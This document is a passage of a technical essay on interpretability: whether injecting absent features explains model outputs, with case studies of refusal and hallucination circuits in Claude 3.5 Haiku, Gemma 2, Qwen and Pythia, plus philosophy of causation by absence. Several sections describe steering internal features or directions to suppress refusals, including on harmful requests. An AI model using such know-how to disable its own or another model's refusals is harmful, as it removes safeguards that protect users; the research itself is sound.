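A common picture is of a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a different one, in which a counterweight is at work all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons on a scale *λ*, where 1 is the natural value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how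 much each later component supported the correct verdict:

contribution = *b* + *gλ*

Here *b* is the component's baseline and *g* is its response to the neurons, which is negative for a counterweight. With *b* = 0.5 and *g* = −1.5, for example, a counterweight contributes −1 at the natural value, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 at full reversal. These contributions lie on a straight line, but someone who tested only the natural value and the midpoint would see a negative contribution become positive and might conclude that a backup had switched on.

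Before testing any doses, the team used the models' weights to choose 81 components that the neurons could influence. Of these, 68 responded reliably, including 52 that acted as counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The response levelled off beyond full reversal.

A model may have both backups and counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As researchers removed ten attention heads that retrieve information, some later heads (the backups) contributed more, while heads that normally suppress repeated words (the counterweights) suppressed less. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads but cut their direct connections to selected later heads. The counterweights still suppressed less, but the backups no longer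 contributed more. Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation for self-repair, but this result suggests it doesn't cover every case.

The distinction affects how to interpret an injection that has a smaller effect than expected. If an injected feature adds 3 logits per unit of strength and a counterweight removes 1, the net effect is 2 logits per unit at every strength, so it keeps growing as strength increases. A backup that switches on above some strength would not change the effect of weaker injections, but would flatten the curve above that point. This is an extrapolation, because both studies changed signals already present and did not inject absent features.

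Backup components are hard to find in advance because removing one from an intact model may change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact model. The same comparison could work for injections. The researcher would remove each later component with and without the injection, and look for those whose removal matters much more when the injection is present. Holding those components at their original values would then test whether they were cancelling the injection's effect.

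Models can also compensate for an injection later in the text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) injected features at every token while models answered questions. At intermediate strengths, the models sometimes drifted off topic and then corrected themselves, even though the injection continued. Scoring only the end of such an answer would miss the injection's effect, so researchers should examine the output from the first token.

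### When a failure counts against the hypothesis

An experiment with no successes is informative only if it could have detected the effect. If an injection fails on all 25 poems in a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still about 11%. If it fails on all 250 poems in a larger sample, the limit is about 1.2%. Researchers should therefore report the smallest effect their test could have detected, and set the criteria for success before running it.

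Jacopin did both for the injections at the line break. The tests could have detected success rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder, far below the 70% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results are therefore strong evidence against an effect of that size in these small models with these features. Jacopin still describes the planning result as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Claude is much larger and planning may appear only at greater scale.

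## A worked case: absent "known answer" features

Lindsey and colleagues used questions about four names to test the hypothesis that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer when its "known answer" features are off. This hypothesis is itself about absent features, unlike the one behind the Dallas swap.

### Why the model declines by default

Whether the model declines depends on the format of the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game, a reasonable guess for a system trained to continue text. When they posed the question as a user's message to an assistant, the model apologised instead. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

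The attribution graph for the first token of the apology showed two competing pathways. Features related to sports promoted the names of sports, while "can't answer" features promoted "I apologize", and the second pathway won. The "can't answer" features are typically active where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. On the Batkin question, they received input directly from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant, which is why the team describes declining as the default. They also received input from "unknown name" features, which seem to activate by default whenever a name appears.

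An example with invented numbers shows how these inputs combine with suppression by the "known answer" features. Suppose the "can't answer" features have a threshold of 1 and receive +4 from the features for assistant dialogue, +2 from the "unknown name" features and −6 from fully active "known answer" features. For Batkin, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, so the "can't answer" features are on and the model apologises. Michael Jordan's name turns the "known answer" features on and the "unknown name" features off, so the total is 4 − 6 = −2, which is below the threshold, and the model answers.

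### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The model answers the same question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball", and the graph for that prompt fitted this account. Features specific to Jordan activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features that suppress the "can't answer" features. The features to inject came from this pair of prompts.

When the team activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Features that carried facts about Jordan should have produced "basketball". The model instead guessed, much as it had with the plain text, so the injected features seem to permit an answer without supplying one. The result is weaker evidence about the route by which they do this, because any edit that blocked the apology would probably have led to a similar guess.

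The team also ran the opposite test and inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question. In the numerical example, removing the −6 would leave a total of 4, enough to turn on the "can't answer" features. The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These fit the user's request for a one-word answer and suggest uncertainty, but they are not clear refusals, and the effect was inconsistent. A plausible reason for the weaker result is that the features specific to Jordan were still active and still promoted "basketball".

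### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The next two prompts each asked the model to name one paper by a particular researcher. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model apologised and said it could not confidently name one. The circuit resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features received input from the assistant features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question was active.

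When Lindsey and colleagues injected those features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became weaker and the model invented a paper. The effect grew as they raised the injected activation. The injected features came from a question about sport but affected the answer to a question about research, so they appear to represent something more general than familiarity with an athlete.

The model gave an answer for Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, instead of apologising. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the field that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. The team suggests that recognising the name suppressed the apology even though the model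 did not know the answer. In the numerical example, "known answer" features at two thirds of their Jordan level would contribute −4, which brings the total to 0 and keeps the "can't answer" features off.

Inhibiting the "known answer" and "known entity" features made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features substantially more active, and eventually the model refused to answer. This test has an advantage over the Batson injection because the features were already active, so it started from a state the model had reached by itself. The Karpathy question is also a natural counterpart to that injection, since in both cases the "known answer" features were on, the model lacked the fact, and it made up an answer. This makes it less likely that the invented Batson paper was only a product of an unnatural internal state.

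### Results that did not fit

According to the graphs, "unknown name" features promote the "can't answer" features, so injecting "unknown name" features into the Jordan question should have pushed the model towards an apology. The injection was not enough to make the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues list this among several unexpected results, although most of their interventions on the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features supported the proposed circuit.

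The failure does not rule out the hypothesis. In the numerical example, injecting the "unknown name" features at their natural level gives 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, which is still below the threshold because the "known answer" features remain on. At twice the natural level, the total would be 2 and the "can't answer" features would activate. Even then the model might not apologise, because the apology would have to outweigh strong support for "basketball", while on the Batkin question it only had to outweigh a guess. Injecting the "unknown name" features while inhibiting the "known answer" features would show whether the two signals were cancelling each other.

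The team also needed intervention strengths that were "quite high" relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. They reasonably conclude that the features and connections they identified capture "only a part of the story". The two successful injections show that "known answer" features can stop the model from declining to answer, but if those features were the whole mechanism, their natural level should have been enough. They report detailed results for only four names, too few to estimate how often the mechanism works.

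### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues' account builds on earlier work with sparse autoencoders. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar basketball players, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. They asked the model for facts about each entity and classed it as known if the model got at least two right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

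For each entity type, they scored every feature by the share of known entities on which it was active, minus the share of unknown ones, measured at the last token of the entity's name. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that scored 0.8 for players but 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 for all four types. They chose an "unknown entity" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. This method gives a much broader basis for selection than a single pair of prompts.

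Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the "unknown entity" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four entity types. Increasing the "known entity" feature lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent a birth date for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown entity" direction, refusals fell sharply. This result is more relevant to the model's natural behaviour than the steering results are, because it shows what happens when the signal is missing. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

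The pattern is almost the reverse of the one in Haiku, where the "known answer" injection worked and the "unknown name" injection failed. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. The "unknown entity" feature is usually already active on questions about unknown entities, so increasing it mostly amplifies existing activity. But Ferrando and colleagues also give an example that closely matches the failed Jordan test. Gemma normally answered a question about where the basketball player LeBron James was born, but it declined when the "unknown entity" feature was increased.

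Injection strength could also explain this. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, enough for the injected component to outweigh the original one after normalisation.

Another possible explanation involves attention. In Gemma, the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend more to familiar names. Increasing the "unknown entity" feature reduced this attention even when the name was familiar, which would make the fact harder to retrieve. If Lindsey and colleagues froze the attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their perturbation experiments, the "unknown name" features in Haiku could not have reduced attention to the name. Repeating the Jordan injection with attention recomputed would test this explanation directly.

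The two studies also measure outcomes differently. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two Gemma features, uses a wider definition that includes expressing uncertainty and rejecting the question's premise. Haiku's "Underspecified" would arguably count under the wider definition, but a search for stock phrases would probably miss it.

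*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes steering a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, along a single direction that represents how familiar an entity is. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known entities to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered it to zero for unknown and invented ones. Like a swap, a shift along one direction can strengthen the signal that a name is known while weakening the signal that it is unknown, or the reverse. This may be why steering worked where injecting one group of features did not.

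The same study found that familiarity comes in degrees. Among well-known athletes, the questions Gemma-4 refused were mostly about those with lower familiarity, although it refused only seven. This is consistent with Haiku's "known answer" features activating partially for Karpathy.

### Recognition without refusal in base models

If fine-tuning creates the default of declining to answer, a model without fine-tuning should still distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones but should not decline. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found this combination in Pythia, a family of open models with no assistant training. They replaced real names in factual sentences with invented ones and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the end of the name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifier separated real from invented names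 with an AUROC above 0.9. Yet the models strongly preferred specific answers for both kinds of name, even when a vaguer answer would have been correct.

Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, then used them to change refusals in the chat version. This also suggests that fine-tuning may have connected an existing recognition signal to a new response.

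A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a direct attempt to repeat the Batkin and Jordan experiment in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The author took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and injected all of them into "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The probability of "basketball" changed as follows:

| Strength | "Basketball" | Most likely next word |
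|---|---|---|
| No injection | 3.4% | golf |
| 1 | 8.7% | golf |
| 2 | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5 | 1.6% | course |

The result shows that information about one person can be transferred to another name. The injected features included whatever the model represents about Jordan, presumably including his connection with basketball. The post presents the result as evidence that entity-recognition features can induce a hallucination, but this doesn't establish that recognition permits an answer. This base model had no default refusal for the injection to remove.

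The post's ablation results give less support to the idea of a small recognition circuit. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The author also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Removing these lowered the probability by only 1.8%. The author suggests that recognition may be spread over thousands of features in this model, or that the per-layer transcoders may have failed to isolate it.

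### Models that answer by default

Some fine-tuned models seem to have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the model tries to answer by default and that a cue, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal.

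Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found several associated with refusals but no comparable feature for wrong answers. This fits the proposed default, but it is weaker evidence than the pattern of refusals because the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations and could have missed such a feature.

One of the refusal features promotes words such as "As", which open phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei pushed the model's state in this feature's direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. A push less than half the length of the residual stream made a refusal opening the most likely first token in all 30 cases. But only about a third of the completed responses were refusals, because the model often began with "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening word without editing the internal state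 had the same effect. Researchers should therefore score the complete response, since an injection may produce the opening word of a refusal without producing a refusal.

Pushing Qwen away from refusal had an effect similar to the Batkin injection. At the strongest setting, Qwen gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had declined, while 93% of its originally correct answers stayed correct. Stopping the refusal mostly produced guesses and did not reveal facts that the model had been withholding.

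Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku and Gemma 2 because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. This rate is consistent with a default refusal, but it could also come from a sensitive trigger. Only an internal test, such as injecting "known answer" features, could distinguish the two.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much each attention head and MLP favoured answering over declining. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to change the outcome. On average, the models still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

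This doesn't necessarily conflict with a model that declines by default. The test questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, and didn't depend on whether the model recognised a name. A default can also take effect in late layers, so the order of the components doesn't show which response is the default.

Nguyen and colleagues found an imbalance like the one in Haiku. Strongly amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but amplifying the components that favour refusing by up to 1,000 times did not eliminate mistaken answers. For a model to refuse, support for answering may therefore have to fall as well as support for refusing rise. This is only an analogy for the failed Jordan injection, because the study amplified whole components and did not inject absent features.

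A remaining question is whether "known answer" features are specific to knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed a direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named a real or a fictional entity. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors had no such effects. But the direction also changed how often the model declined ambiguous questions and harmful requests, so it must partly represent declining in general.

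The "known answer" features in Haiku might have a similarly broad effect. To find out, researchers could inject them while the model processes ambiguous questions and harmful requests, using the strength that made it name a sport for Batkin. If the model answered those too, the features would be suppressing refusals in general, and the Batkin result would be weaker evidence for a circuit that checks whether the model knows the answer.

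### Predictions and results for Claude 3.5 Haiku

The predictions below follow from Lindsey and colleagues' proposed circuit.

| Intervention | Predicted result | Observed result | Part of the hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject "known answer" and "known entity" features, Batkin question | The model names a sport | It named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess | These features can stop the default refusal |
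| Inhibit "known answer" features, Jordan question | The model declines or expresses doubt | It sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" | These features normally hold back the refusal |
| Inject "unknown name" features, Jordan question | The model declines | It did not decline | Unfamiliar names promote a refusal |
| Inject "known answer" features, Batson question | The "can't answer" features weaken and the model invents a paper | Both happened, and the effect grew with the dose | The same features work on a different subject |
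| Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features, Karpathy question | The "can't answer" features strengthen and the model declines | Both happened, but the refusal required substantial inhibition | Recognising a name can cause an invented answer |

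## Does a successful injection show that the absence explained the output?

Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped declining the question about Michael Batkin when researchers switched on its "known answer" features. It is tempting to conclude that the model had declined because those features were off. The experiment alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because it involves three separate claims:

- the injection claim, that setting the feature to a chosen value changes the output
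- the counterfactual claim, that the output would have been different if the feature had come on naturally
- the explanatory claim, that the feature's absence is part of the reason for the original output

An injection directly tests only the injection claim. That claim can be true when the other two are false, and the explanatory claim can be true even when the injection fails.

### Necessity, sufficiency and counterfactual dependence

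Most causal experiments on neural networks rely on counterfactual dependence, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains that an event E counterfactually depends on C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. Here C is the inactivity of the "known answer" features and E is the apology. In the original run, the features were off and the model apologised. The injection turns them on to test whether the apology disappears.

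A successful injection therefore suggests that the absence was necessary for the apology on this prompt, with everything else left as it was, but not that it was sufficient. The "known answer" features are presumably also off while the model writes a poem about rain, yet it doesn't apologise. The apology also needs active causes, such as the features for assistant dialogue.

The result also applies only to an artificial activation, which often lacks the other features that normally accompany the injected one. The counterfactual claim is about what would have happened if the model had recognised the name without intervention. It would then probably have activated facts about the person too, and those facts could themselves have changed the output.

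### A small model of declining

A structural model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In this simplified example, *K* is the activation of a "known answer" feature, which is 0 when the feature is off and 1 at its natural level. The language model declines to answer whenever a "can't answer" feature is on.

In the simplest version, "can't answer" is on when *K* is below 1. On the original prompt *K* is 0, so the model declines. Setting *K* to 1 makes it answer. All three claims are true in this version.

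Now suppose the user asks for Michael Batkin's home address, and a "private information" feature also turns "can't answer" on. Setting *K* to 1 doesn't stop the refusal, because the request is still private. Removing the "private information" feature doesn't stop it either, because the name is still unknown. The model answers only if the researcher does both. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes that are each sufficient, so the injection fails even though the absence of "known answer" contributes to the refusal.

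In the last version, only "private information" controls "can't answer", so *K* has no effect on it. But if *K* reaches 5, it promotes answers through another route strongly enough to outweigh the refusal. This route is a hidden pathway, because *K* never exceeds 1 on natural prompts. Injecting *K* at 6 therefore succeeds, even though its absence had nothing to do with the refusal.

| Version | Injection at 1 | Injection at 6 | Does the absence contribute? |
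|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Answers | Answers | Yes |
| Two sufficient causes | Declines | Declines | Yes |
| High-dose route | Declines | Answers | No |

In this example, testing both doses distinguishes all three versions. The dose of 6 alone would not distinguish the first from the last, and the natural dose alone would not distinguish the last two. A real network, however, could combine the versions.

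### Overdetermination in neural networks

Mueller illustrates overdetermination with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the breakage doesn't depend on either one alone. If Suzy's rock arrives first, this is preemption, because her throw stops Billy's from having an effect. Researchers can discover preemption by removing the first cause and looking for a backup. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because removing either one reveals nothing.

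In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy was common. Separate causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Suppose the absence of the "known answer" signal and the private request each add 3 logits to a refusal's lead over an answer. Injecting "known answer" cuts the lead from 6 to 3. The model still declines, but the absence's contribution can be measured in the logits. If the refusal signal had already levelled off, the same injection might leave the lead almost unchanged.

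Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones, to find causes that ablation misses. A component would enter the causal graph if ablating it weakened the behaviour or injecting it produced the behaviour. This rule is useful for listing candidates, but it is too broad for explaining a particular output because it would include the feature with the high-dose route.

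### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how several components can combine to affect another. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are on. In an OR gate, one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds to the effect.

The kind of gate determines which experiments can detect it. When every input is on, switching one off disables an AND gate and weakens an ADDER gate, but an OR gate keeps working. When every input is off, switching one on activates an OR gate and partly activates an ADDER gate, but has no effect on an AND gate.

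Chen and colleagues used this asymmetry to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They replaced activations from a normal prompt with ones from an altered prompt, then did the reverse. They labeled a connection AND if it mattered only in the first test, OR if it mattered only in the second, and ADDER if it mattered in both. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections from each gate. Removing one connection from an AND gate had about the same effect as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate had little effect, and removing two from an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than removing one.

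In the circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, OR gates almost always received inputs from components with the same function, so these components seem to back each other up. AND gates usually combined different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which is consistent with Mueller's point that causes in networks usually add up. The sorting can misclassify connections when the two tests select very different numbers of them, and it can't identify some kinds of gate, such as one that responds only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

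The model refuses the home-address request if the name is unknown or the request is private, so refusal is an OR gate. Answering is an AND gate in the same circuit, because the model answers only if the name is known and the request is not private. Injecting only one absent feature can fail to reveal an AND gate like this.

When an injection fails, the researcher can test whether the "known answer" features matter by removing them from a prompt that the model answers, such as a harmless question about Michael Jordan. If the model then declines, the features matter, even though injecting them into the home-address question had no effect. This result is a reason to look for another missing condition before rejecting the hypothesis.

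### The problem of too many absences

Even when an output does depend counterfactually on a feature's absence, that dependence may not explain much. *Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004) gives the example of Flora, who normally waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and they die. The orchids would have lived if Flora had watered them, but also if another neighbour, or a stranger on the other side of the world, had watered them. If counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, everyone's failure to water the orchids caused their death.

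The same problem arises in language models on a larger scale. Almost any of the 30 million features in Haiku's largest dictionary could displace "Austin" as the answer to the Dallas question if injected strongly enough at every token, but it would be absurd to count the absence of each one as a reason the model answered "Austin".

Limiting injections to natural strengths would shorten the list of absences that could be cited as explanations. But if only 0.1% of the 30 million features changed the answer at their natural strength, 30,000 absences would remain, and testing whether the output changes would not show which of them explained the answer.

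### Denying that absences are causes

Beebee's solution is to deny that absences cause anything. On her view, causation is a relation between events, and a failure to water orchids is not an event. It can still be true that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them. This explanation gives information about the events leading to their death, which included no watering by Flora, and about what would have happened if she had watered them.

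Beebee accepts that the orchids also died because a stranger didn't water them. That explanation is true but usually useless, and which explanation is useful depends on why someone is asking. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, objects that people believe the stranger's failure was not a cause, rather than merely leaving it unmentioned. If people mistake explanations for causes, as Beebee suggests, they should also mistake the stranger's failure for a cause, since it fits her account of explanation too.

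*Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) proposes two kinds of causation. In production, one event helps bring about another through a chain of intermediate events. In dependence, the second event would not have happened without the first. An absence can take part in dependence but not in production.

The distinction between production and dependence suits circuit tracing well. An attribution graph shows something close to production, so absent features don't appear in it, while an injection tests dependence. The "can't answer" features can therefore produce an apology that also depends on the "known answer" features being inactive.

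Hall also shows that an absence can matter in one setting and not in another, even when the active causes are identical. Suppose neuron *a* makes neuron *e* fire. Neuron *d* could block *e*, but *d* fires only if both *b* and *c* do. If *c* fires, *e* fires only because *b* stays silent. If *c* is silent too, *b* makes no difference because *d* would stay off anyway, yet the chain from *a* to *e* is the same in both cases. Two prompts with matching active pathways can likewise differ in which absences matter, so a researcher can't assume that an injection result from one applies to the other.

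When Haiku answers the question about Jordan, the "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, which would otherwise have stopped it from answering. Philosophers call this double prevention and disagree about whether it is causation. Hall counts it as dependence without production. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, calls such negative cases "quasi-causation". Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that it isn't causation if the preventer is stopped before it has begun to prevent anything.

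A circuit researcher doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the output can depend on the suppression under any of these views. But an output still depends on just as many absences under each view. For Beebee, the purpose of the explanation determines which absences to cite, and Hall sets that question aside.

### Restricting absences by norms or defaults

McGrath instead tries to separate the absences that are causes from the rest. In her main example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, while Carlos, who lives in Australia, has never heard of the plant. She proposes that an omission causes an event if the omitted act is a "normal would-be preventer" of that event. Barry's watering fits this description because, if something had prevented the plant's death, it would have been normal for his watering to do so.

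McGrath uses "normal" to mean what is supposed to happen according to some standard. The standard may come from a promise or from the function of an object or organ. Alarm clocks are supposed to ring and hearts are supposed to pump blood, even if a particular clock or heart often fails. McGrath rejects the simpler proposal that the relevant absence is the one whose missing event came closest to happening. If Barry were a habitual liar, a passing neighbour might have been more likely than Barry to save the plant, but Barry's broken promise would still be a cause of its death.

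Beebee had considered a similar restriction and rejected it because facts about causes shouldn't depend on human norms. This objection is less serious for circuits if the standard is a feature's usual function in the model. If "known answer" features normally hold back refusals and tax-law features don't, the absence of "known answer" features explains a refusal better than the absence of tax-law features does. But to avoid assuming the circuit being tested, a researcher has to establish that function with other evidence, such as what happens when the features are removed on prompts where they are active.

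The choice of standard can also reverse the result. The "known answer" features are off on most text, so their absence is statistically normal. McGrath requires only that some standard in the situation applies, so a researcher could easily choose one that suits the hypothesis. *Absence and Abnormality* adds that accounts based on normality give wrong predictions for some kinds of double prevention, and Haiku's proposed refusal circuit has a double prevention structure.

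Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of causes in structural models. In a later version, a set of conditions is a cause if changing all of them would change the outcome but changing only some of them would not. Other variables can be held at their actual values in either test. In the home-address example, the unknown name and the private request together form a cause, so the absence is part of a cause even though injecting the missing feature alone has no effect.

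The definition still allows many absences to count as causes. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank causes, placing a cause higher if the alternative that changes the outcome is more normal. For the Batkin question, a recognised name is a more normal alternative than an active tax-law feature. The ranking is useful, but researchers still have to decide what makes one internal state more normal than another.

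No definition of causation has settled every difficult case. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for some cases of double prevention. A refusal circuit could contain all three structures, so applying one formal definition shouldn't replace the experiments.

### Using a source prompt as the contrast

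Another way to limit which absences count as explanations is to ask a more specific question. Asking "Why did the model decline for Batkin but name a sport for Jordan?" leaves far fewer possible answers than asking "Why did the model decline?" Tax-law features are off on both prompts, so their absence can't explain the difference.

Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, recommend this approach to absences in general. They find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer unsatisfactory, and propose combining contrastive explanations with research into the processes that actually produce an event. A contrastive pair of prompts supplies the contrastive explanation, and circuit tracing can supply much of the research into processes. James Woodward, who defines causes by the effects of interventions, likewise accepts that causal judgements depend partly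 on which alternatives people take seriously.

A source prompt gives an explicit alternative to compare with the original prompt, and the explanation depends on which source prompt is chosen. If the source prompt asks about Jordan, what was missing may be recognition of the name. If it asks about Batkin but first states that he plays tennis, what was missing may be a fact in the prompt. Both explanations can be correct because they answer different questions. A claim about why the model declined should therefore specify the comparison.

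The source prompt also differs from the original prompt in more than the feature being tested. Besides features for known answers, the question about Jordan activates features for basketball and for Jordan himself. These other features are also absent on the Batkin prompt, and their absence could explain the difference in output equally well. Mueller describes a similar case in which one component detects geography terms and another detects political terms, but both have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of questions. More varied source prompts help to separate such features. For example, the question about Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar to the model but whose work is not, can separate recognizing a name from knowing about the person's work.

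An absence can explain little even when it is found using a good contrast. The California features are active on the Oakland prompt and inactive on the Dallas prompt, but the Texas features active on the Dallas prompt already explain the output "Austin".

The Batkin case is different because some of the active causes of the apology, including the features for assistant dialogue, are also present when the user asks about Jordan. Something else must explain the different response. The absence of "known answer" features is a plausible candidate, but so is the presence of "unknown name" features, which are active only for Batkin. A researcher can test the "unknown name" features by removing them without injecting anything. If the model then names a sport, the explanation has to include their presence as well as any absence.

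### Stimulation and normal function in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate neurons. In experiments published in 1990, William Newsome and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which way a field of dots was moving, and electrically stimulated small groups of neurons in the visual cortex. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction that those neurons normally responded to most strongly.

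An electrode makes many neighbouring neurons fire together in an unnatural pattern, so this result alone could not show how monkeys normally judge motion. The case was made much stronger by evidence that the neurons responded to motion without stimulation and that damage to the area made the monkeys worse at the task.

Removing activity can also mislead. In later experiments, temporarily silencing rats' motor cortex disrupted a learned movement that rats could still perform after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden loss of input probably disturbed other regions that could function without it. A removal test in a language model can have the same weakness, because later layers may respond badly to an unusual internal state even if they don't normally need the removed feature.

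### A graded standard of evidence

Several tests can strengthen the claim that the feature's absence explained the output, though no single experiment establishes it. Each test addresses a different way a successful injection could mislead. Some can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so researchers should weigh the results together.

#### Success near the natural strength

The injected features should change the output when they are set to about the activation level they reach on the source prompt. An effect at that level is less likely to result only from an unusually strong injection, and it is better evidence that the output would have been different if the features had been active. The Haiku results are weak by this standard because the interventions needed quite high strengths.

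An injection that fails at natural strength doesn't rule out the absence as an explanation, because the injected group of features may be incomplete or the output may have another sufficient cause. Injecting the feature while removing a suspected second cause can reveal an AND gate.

#### The reverse effect where the feature is active

The researcher should also remove the feature on the source prompt. If "known answer" features hold back refusals, removing them should make the model more likely to decline. That result would add evidence that the model uses the features on natural inputs. Removal also avoids having to invent an activation value, because zero is a natural reference point.

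Removal and injection don't have to succeed together. If several features can each prevent a refusal, removing one may have no effect because the others are enough, so the researcher should remove them as a group. If removal works but injection doesn't, the original prompt may lack some other condition for answering. In Haiku, inhibiting the "known answer" features had a clearer effect on the Karpathy question than on the Jordan question, so the evidence from the removal test is mixed.

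#### Later activity that matches the source run

After the injection, later features in the proposed circuit should behave as they do on the source prompt. Under the "known answer" hypothesis, the "can't answer" features should switch off before the model names a sport. If they stay on and the answer still changes, the injection probably changed it through some other path in the model.

Only the features that the hypothesis places after the injected one need to match their source values. Basketball features should be on for Jordan but can stay off for Batkin, since recognising a name doesn't provide a fact about the person. If the hypothesis predicts changes in 20 later features and 18 move close to their source values, the proposed route is much more plausible than if only the output changes.

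A successful injection adds evidence about how the feature affects the output. It doesn't establish that the feature's absence was the relevant difference between the prompts, because injecting an irrelevant feature could activate the same later steps.

#### Tests of rival absent features

To test whether the proposed feature is special, the researcher should inject other features that are active on the source prompt and absent on the original. In the Batkin case, these might include features for famous athletes, basketball and Jordan himself. The researcher should inject each group at its natural strength, at the same token and over the same layers.

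Another useful test is to inject every feature on the list except the proposed one. Suppose injecting all the features makes the model answer 90% of the time, but leaving out "known answer" reduces this to 10%. The other absences then explain little without it. If the figure stays at 90%, the other features are enough without "known answer", and a claim that singles it out needs more support.

Preventing the refusal by injecting a rival feature doesn't refute the original hypothesis. If either feature could have prevented the refusal, the refusal depended on both being absent. The researcher can then test prompts on which only one of the two is naturally active, to see whether that feature can prevent a refusal.

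#### The reason for the absence

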